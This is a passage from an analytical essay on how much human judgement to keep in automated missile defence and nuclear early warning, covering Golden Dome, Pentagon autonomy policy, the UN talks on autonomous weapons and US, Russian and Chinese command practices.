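The number of missiles supports her argument as much as their speed does. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes an attendee at a Pentagon briefing for companies, who said planners now have to think about dozens or hundreds of missiles from Russia or China instead of a handful. If 100 missiles rise within a minute and one officer spends ten seconds approving the response to each, the officer needs almost 17 minutes, but the engines burn for only three minutes.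 Approving all 100 responses within 30 seconds would take 34 officers.

A single approval can cover the defence against a whole attack, so nobody has to approve each shot. 100 rockets rising together are also much harder to mistake for something harmless than one rocket is, so the evidence is clearest when there are too many targets for individual decisions. The exception is a computer fault, which can show thousands of missiles as easily as two, as happened in June 1980.

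Porter's argument is also much weaker outside the boost phase. By the rough calculation above, ten seconds of decision time in midcourse would raise the number of interceptors needed by about 2 per cent. Making every layer automatic because the boost phase is short of time would give up human decisions in midcourse, where there is time for them.

The US Army has a different reason for automating: it wants to need fewer soldiers. In 2025 General Lozano, who runs its missile programmes, told Defense News how the Army might adapt its equipment for Golden Dome. A launcher today has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. Lozano imagined missiles kept in containers or in the ground, tested remotely, with someone visiting every couple of weeks.

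He described a procedure for the control centres of IBCS, the network that lets any launcher use any radar. The Army would list everything operators do at their terminals, work out which data prompt each action, write down how a person gets from those data to a decision, and then program AI to do the same. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to detect that a decision was outside its authority and pass the case to a person. The Army had also begun talking to Anduril, a defence company that had bought the developer of the IBCS fire control software.

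The tasks on such a list would differ greatly in how much human judgement they need. One of Lozano's examples is checking that a system's clock agrees with satellite time. A computer does this better than a soldier, and automating it loses no useful judgement. Deciding that a track is hostile is different, because the operator may know something that is not in the data, such as that a friendly aircraft has radio trouble.

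The trigger points are a sensible precaution, but they work only when the software can detect cases it can't handle. The British Tornado shot down in 2003 met all of the Patriot computer's criteria for a missile, so a trigger based on uncertainty would probably not have gone off. When the software does hand a case back to a person, it has already used some of the time, and the person may not have been following the case.

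Lozano did not say that people should stop approving shots. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at Booz Allen, went further and spoke of moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control. He thought this could reduce a team of a dozen to two. Booz Allen hopes to sell such systems, so Wald is not neutral. Under his plan, two supervisors would have to follow what twelve people used to do, with nobody else there to notice a mistake.

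### Why have a person approve each launch?

The Army still requires a person to decide whether Patriot fires, after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003. A defence that attacks missiles in the boost phase has no friendly fighters to avoid, but it could mistake a space rocket for a missile. More than 300 rockets a year now put satellites into orbit, and in its first minute of flight one can look very much like a long-range missile.

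If a fully automatic defence watched 300 such launches a year and wrongly fired at one in 1,000, it would shoot at a harmless rocket about once every three years. The rocket might be Russian or Chinese and carry a crew, and debris would fall along its path. An officer who knows that a launch has been announced, or that there is no crisis, could stop the shot. A computer could use launch announcements too, but someone would have to think of including them, along with every other harmless explanation.

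However, an officer with ten seconds and one screen may add little. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and approved the computer's mistake, and experiments on automation bias suggest that this was not unusual. Human approval is worthwhile only if the officer has information that the computer lacks, or enough time to question its conclusion. A second officer with a separate source of data and the power to stop the shot could provide this. Alternatively, the computer could fire first and the officer could decide whether to abort while the interceptor is on its way.

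That arrangement doesn't reduce the interceptor's reach. If it launches at 65 seconds and hits at 175, the officer has most of 110 seconds to call it off, several times as long as anyone would get before the launch. A mistake that the officer catches wastes one interceptor. Calling it off requires a reliable radio link, and the designers have to choose what the interceptor does if no message arrives. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat the defence by jamming the link. If it continues, the officer is on the loop, and the same jamming removes any human control over the shot.

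### Would the interceptor hit anything?

All these positions assume that saving seconds would make the defence work, which Wright doubts. After reaching the missile, the interceptor must still hit it while it accelerates and possibly dodges, and the rocket's bright plume shows only roughly where its body is. The kill vehicle needs so much fuel for these last manoeuvres that its mass rises from 30 kg to 95 kg, more than the 40 to 80 kg Booz Allen had proposed for a whole satellite.

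Wright also considered satellites weighing 240 kg, three times as much as the heaviest proposed. If 2,000 of them were evenly spaced, they would cover 23 per cent of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees with no time allowed for a decision, and about 10 per cent with 30 seconds allowed. An attacker can calculate where the satellites will be and launch through the gaps, so Wright considers partial coverage practically the same as none. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites even with no decision time, and over most of the area they could still engage only one missile at a time. The attacker could also shoot some of them down beforehand with cheap short-range missiles. A successful hit would probably leave the warhead intact, to come down short of its target.

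Guetlein insists that the technology for Golden Dome exists today and that the difficulty is integrating it. He also argues the defence does not have to be perfect, because each addition makes an attacker less sure of success. Wright's calculations are about one company's proposal. The Space Force gave 18 companies contracts for prototypes in November 2025, and the Pentagon may choose heavier satellites or more of them. But the physics Wright uses applies to all of these designs, and it makes a partial defence against a capable enemy hard to justify.

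The benefit of firing without human approval depends on the interceptor working, but the danger of a mistaken shot depends less on how well it works. A space rocket takes no evasive action and carries no countermeasures, and its launch may be announced days ahead, so an interceptor that is useless against a determined enemy could still destroy it.

### Rules set in advance

People can also decide before the attack. Commanders set the conditions, and the computer fires by itself only at missiles that meet them. A rule might cover rockets that rise from a particular missile field in the next six hours, head towards the United States and do not match an announced space launch. In every other case the computer would hold fire or refer the decision to a person. Safeguard's single release by the president and the doctrines that crews load into Aegis are older versions of this approach.

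People still exercise a good deal of judgement in such a system. They have to choose where and when it operates, how strong the evidence must be, and how many interceptors to keep back. They can take days to decide, argue with lawyers and run simulated battles, which an operator with ten seconds can't do. But they can't examine the particular case an operator would face. The broad criteria that the Tornado met were also a judgement someone made in advance.

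Limiting how long the computer is authorised to fire greatly reduces the danger. With 300 space launches a year, an average of 0.2 take place in any six hours. If the computer wrongly fires at one launch in 1,000, the risk of hitting a harmless rocket is about one in 5,000 during a six-hour authorisation, compared with about one in four if the authorisation runs all year.

A boost-phase defence that is switched on only in a crisis gives no protection against a surprise attack, while one that is always ready to fire by itself carries the full yearly risk of firing by mistake. Commanders could use a strict rule for ordinary days and a looser one for a crisis. On an ordinary day, for example, the computer might fire without a person's approval only if at least ten missiles were rising together. Firing at a single missile would need an officer's approval, and the missile might get through while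 the officer was deciding. That seems to be the better mistake to risk in peacetime, when a single rocket is far more likely to be a satellite launch or a test than an attack, even though a missile that got through could hit a city.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the same shift in general terms. As systems become more autonomous, people increasingly exercise judgement through design and policy rather than at the moment of action, and they lose the chance to deliberate on the spot. The paper proposes compulsory human checkpoints when an action would cross a defined threshold of escalation, and records that can be audited later. People would be more involved in high-risk decisions, and systems could have more autonomy in urgent ones.

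Boost-phase defence shows the weak point of this proposal. Firing at a Russian or Chinese rocket is about as risky and as urgent as a decision can be, so the two parts of the advice conflict. The checkpoint would have to come earlier, when somebody switches on the looser rule, because there may be hours for a person to make that decision properly.

### Who answers for a mistake?

If the computer follows a rule and shoots down the wrong rocket, the commander can point out that senior officials approved the rule. Those officials relied on tests, the testers used the data they were given, and the supervisor had only a few seconds to act. Annett and Giordano call this a diffusion of responsibility. It is not unique to autonomous weapons, since the loss of the Tornado also had several causes outside the crew's control.

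A state can pay for an error without deciding which person was to blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensation gives the families some redress, but it does little to make the next officer more careful.

Advance authorisation could make individual responsibility clearer than it is now, if the military wanted that. Each rule could list the officer who approved it, the evidence that officer had, and when the rule expires. After an accident, investigators could tell whether the rule was bad or the software had misapplied a good one. They would still have trouble assigning responsibility for errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a rule that covers thousands of possible situations will lead to some of those.

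### The Pentagon's directive

American policy does not forbid any of these arrangements. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Those who authorise or operate such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

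The directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a special review by senior officials before development and again before they enter service. It exempts some systems under human supervision, including those that defend a manned base or ship against attacks that are "time-critical" or meant to saturate the defence. The exempt systems may fire by themselves at objects such as missiles, but not at people. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special fit this description well.

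A fully autonomous Golden Dome would be a poor fit for the exemption, which is for local defence. A satellite that attacks a rocket over Asia to protect a city in America is hard to describe as local. If nobody supervised the system, as Porter's position seems to imply, that would also rule out the exemption. The Pentagon could still build it, but only if the senior officials approved it first or the deputy secretary of defence waived the review for urgent military need.

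The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Under the new text, an autonomous weapon should complete its engagements within the time and geographical area its commanders intended, and otherwise stop or request input from an operator. This is close to requiring advance authorisation.

The Pentagon had apparently not replaced its definitions of autonomous weapons by July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about how to update them. On 2 October Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for organising it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The definitions may not last much longer, because a command whose whole purpose is to use such weapons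 will have an interest in lighter rules.

### The UN talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will instead work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

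Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty and blames both powers, but his account agrees with Jurist's on the outcome.

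A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not change missile defence much. UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, which would include a Patriot battery in automatic mode. But campaigners are most concerned about machines that attack people. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control". Since 2021 it has proposed limits on what types of target a weapon may attack by itself, where and for how long, together with human supervision and the ability to switch it off. It has not asked for a person to approve every shot at a missile.

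## Does faster processing give national leaders more time to decide?

Ordering nuclear retaliation by mistake is more dangerous than firing an interceptor by mistake, because it could start a nuclear war, while the interceptor may destroy an airliner or a space rocket. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". He was thinking of Soviet submarines off the East Coast, whose missiles could reach the White House in six to eight minutes.

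*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles launched from submarines.

### From launch to order

An infrared satellite normally detects the missile first, and a ground radar confirms it several minutes later. Meanwhile officers at the command posts confer. If they judge the attack to be real, the conference grows to include the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces.

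An aide who always stays near the president carries the war plans and secure communications equipment. To give an order, the president chooses one of the prepared options and proves his identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it over several radio and satellite links at once. The crews who receive the message check that it is genuine, and two people have to act together to launch. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall a missile.

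Governments do not publish how long each step takes, so the time budget below is only an illustration. The deadline is when the attacking warheads reach the American missile silos. The budget allows five minutes for the last step, close to the four minutes that Hillary Clinton, a former secretary of state, mentioned in a 2016 presidential debate.

| Step | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 10-minute flight |
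|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the missile and a computer forms a track | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Missile rises into a radar's view | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Officers assess the warning | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| President joins and hears a briefing | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Order goes out and crews launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 12 minutes | none (3 minutes short) |

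Some of these steps can overlap, which would leave a little more time, but a president who wanted to launch the silo missiles before a submarine attack hit them would still have almost no time to think.

### What a faster computer could save

Computers already do their parts of this sequence quickly. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for AI that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile threats. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

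About half of the first minute in the time budget passes before a satellite can reliably detect the missile, so instant processing would save at most 30 seconds of that minute. It would save nothing while the missile is below the radar's horizon, and very little while crews check codes and turn keys.

Sometimes no radar covers the missile's path, and faster software cannot replace the missing radar data. The United States has shut down two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, which Hays thinks has left it more exposed to missiles from that direction.

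Speeding up the officers' assessment could save more time. If clearer data let them finish in one minute instead of three, the president would gain two minutes. With the 30 seconds added, the president would have 14.5 minutes in a land-based attack instead of 12. In a submarine attack, the available time would still be half a minute too short.

A change of policy could give the president far more time. The deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. Hays distinguishes three options: retaliating after confirmed warning of a large attack, after the first nuclear explosions, or after the whole attack is over. The United States deliberately does not reveal which it would choose. If the president were willing to wait, the country could retaliate hours later with missiles from submarines at sea, provided that someone with the authority to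 give the order survived and could still communicate with the submarines.

Computing could therefore help more by keeping communications working than by speeding up warnings. Hays describes AI that could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute messages faster than operators could. If leaders trusted their communications to survive an attack, they would have less reason to act before the first explosion.

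### The case that computing adds time

Supporters of AI in early warning mainly expect it to settle doubts sooner. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted 33 minutes, longer than the warning time Hays expects before a real attack. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make the data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more people.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software could help identify false warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for readings that suggest a broken sensor. Software that looks for such readings might have detected the random numbers in June 1980, although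 a better error check would have caught them too.

These are sensible uses, but the public evidence is mostly plans and descriptions. To judge the Northrop software, outsiders would need to know how many false tracks it removes and how many real missiles it rejects.

Removing most false alarms would give officers much less to check, but they would still need other evidence before believing an alarm. In the earlier example, with 78 false alarms a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of attack, about one alarm in 7,800 was real. If software removed nine in ten of the false alarms and no real ones, about one in 780 would be real.

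A missile defence could relieve the pressure in a different way, by protecting the weapons that a president fears losing. The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in silos. Suppose an attacker sends one warhead at each, and every warhead that gets through has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its silo. Without a defence, 40 missiles survive. If the defence stops half of the warheads, the number is

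200 + 200 × 0.1 = 220

With 220 missiles likely to survive, the president has much less reason to launch on warning. If the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, about 121 missiles survive with the defence and only four without it. This is a good argument for defending silos, which was Safeguard's task, and the defence need not be perfect. The argument applies less well to a nationwide shield such as Golden Dome, because a rival that fears the shield would stop its retaliation may prepare to launch sooner.

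### The case that it takes time away

Faster software may not give the president more time to decide. If officers can assess a warning in one minute instead of three, planners can give the president the two minutes saved, or they can make the faster procedure standard and schedule the launch earlier. Hays warns that automation could lead people to act before a second sensor has confirmed the first one's warning, without enough time to deliberate. He compares this with the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, but the comparison is weak because the crew of the *Vincennes* made that mistake, not the computer.

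War games provide some evidence that leaders turn to automation when their nuclear command is vulnerable to cyberattack. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against its rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command was vulnerable to one. Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, but the vulnerability encouraged them to automate launches or delegate launch authority in advance. Either choice would shorten or remove the leader's own decision.

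*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game about mainly conventional forces, so it shows how such a crisis could develop but not how likely one is.

The effect of a short deadline on the person deciding is harder to study. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president during an apparent missile attack and has about 15 minutes to respond. In an early trial with 79 people, about 90 per cent chose one of the nuclear options. The trial had no comparison group with more time to decide, so the deadline may not explain this result. The participants were also not presidents and knew the attack was simulated.

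A leader may also receive a conclusion without any practical way to check it. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to produce "confidence-scored alerts", which could go to human analysts or automated procedures. For ordinary missile tests, engineers can check whether alerts scored at 97 per cent are right 97 times in 100. They cannot do this for nuclear missile attacks, because none has happened. The score would depend on simulations and on the explanations the designers had thought of, which may be incomplete. In 1960, a US warning system mistook radar echoes from the moon for missiles because its designers had not allowed for them.

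Agahi points out that software may recognise a missile launch without understanding the political and military situation around it. A single missile from a country that has announced a test deserves a different response from the same missile during a war.

She also cites the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed at least 123 children. How much AI contributed is still disputed. But planners of an air strike usually have much longer to check a target than a president would have to check a missile warning.

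Both sides describe plausible mechanisms, but neither has measured how much time real leaders gain or lose. Laboratory experiments on automation bias give some support to the worry that people will accept conclusions without checking them. AI can lengthen conferences only if commanders leave the saved time unused, which software cannot guarantee.

### AI in American nuclear command and warning

By the 1970s American warning satellites automatically recognised heat signatures to separate missile plumes from the background. Newer work uses machine learning for similar tasks. Hays reports that engineers are exploring AI that distinguishes missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using it to pick out missile paths in clutter.

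Strategic Command also wants to use AI in later stages of the process. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" but remain subordinate to people. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a symposium in Omaha that the current modernisation includes integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

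Accounts differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear weapons systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes the integration as under way without adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence and office work, though they mention progress in cybersecurity for nuclear command. Both accounts can be true, because AI can still enter nuclear systems when nuclear uses are a low priority.

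Hays found no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical steps of nuclear command. He ranks possible uses by risk. Predicting when an antenna will need repair ranks low. Sorting the information that leaders see ranks in the middle because it can bias their decisions. Threat assessment by a model that nobody can inspect or verify ranks near the top, as does launching without human authorisation.

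AI could also enter nuclear warning indirectly. Existing warning satellites undergo strict certification to show that they will not introduce errors into nuclear command. The military is now adding large numbers of cheaper satellites and shared data networks, some of which may feed nuclear warning without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to such data when one certified satellite system might be enough to wake the president. If AI has already blended certified and uncertified data, the officers may not be able to separate them.

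### Russia and China

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, in case an American first strike killed its leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically give a lower-ranking official the authority to launch. Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the final decision to a person. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If the official ordered a launch, rockets would have flown over the country, broadcasting the order to the surviving forces.

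In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter was still in service. Its current sensors and rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it now uses AI.

Perimeter may have given Soviet leaders more time. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow, even after his death, does not have to launch on an uncertain warning. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later described this as part of its purpose. The system also created a risk that a natural disaster or an accident would cut communication links and produce false sensor readings at the same moment, leaving a junior officer to decide alone.

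Automation could also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz gave members of the British parliament and the general public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. The experiment was a survey, and a real government might react differently. Still, the result suggests that a leader might give up decision time on purpose, because a threat is more frightening if nobody can reconsider it.

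China shows how better warning can create a new deadline. For decades its leaders planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so they did not need to decide while missiles were in the air. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress on China's military describes a move towards launching a counterstrike before the first warheads land. It estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

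If the missile flies for 30 minutes, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes of warning that they previously lacked. They could use that time to take shelter, disperse their forces and check the data. But they could also feel obliged to launch before the missile arrives, which would leave them much less time to decide than the old plan did. There is no public information on whether or how Chinese warning software uses AI.

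### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia and China did not join the pledge. Britain had also said in its policy on military AI that year that humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons.

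China accepted a narrower commitment on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step that still needs much work.

The US defence act for the 2025 financial year contains a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a stricter draft that would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

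The newest understanding is the vaguest. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Two months earlier, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A working channel could be more useful in a false alarm than another general promise, if officers can reach each other within minutes.

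| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | human involvement in informing and carrying out the decision | how much software may filter the information first |
| United States and China, 2024 | the decision to use nuclear weapons | the warning that leads to it |
| US defence act for 2025 | nuclear safeguards and human action in carrying out an order | how software assesses a warning |
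| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | the decision to launch or detonate | AI in warning and targeting |
| United States and China, 2026 | human involvement in military decisions using AI | what counts as involvement |

Only the 2022 pledge clearly covers warning, because it includes the word "informing". But a government could keep that pledge by having an officer read out the computer's conclusion. Suppose software rejects some radar detections, combines the rest with satellite data and reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. An officer passes this to the president, who orders retaliation. A person has made the decision, as all the pledges require, but software determined nearly everything the president knew about the attack.

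Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) makes the same objection to relying on a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into practical safeguards. Hays proposes safeguards for the United States, such as independent audits, tests by teams that try to deceive the software, and screens that present several options with their disadvantages instead of a yes-or-no choice.

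A useful rule for early warning would be that officers must always be able to see what each sensor detected before software combined the data. They could then check whether the satellites and the radars had detected the same attack independently. Governments could adopt this rule without revealing their war plans, but a rival would find compliance hard to verify. It would be harder to check than the number of missiles in silos, because a program that filters warnings can change overnight.
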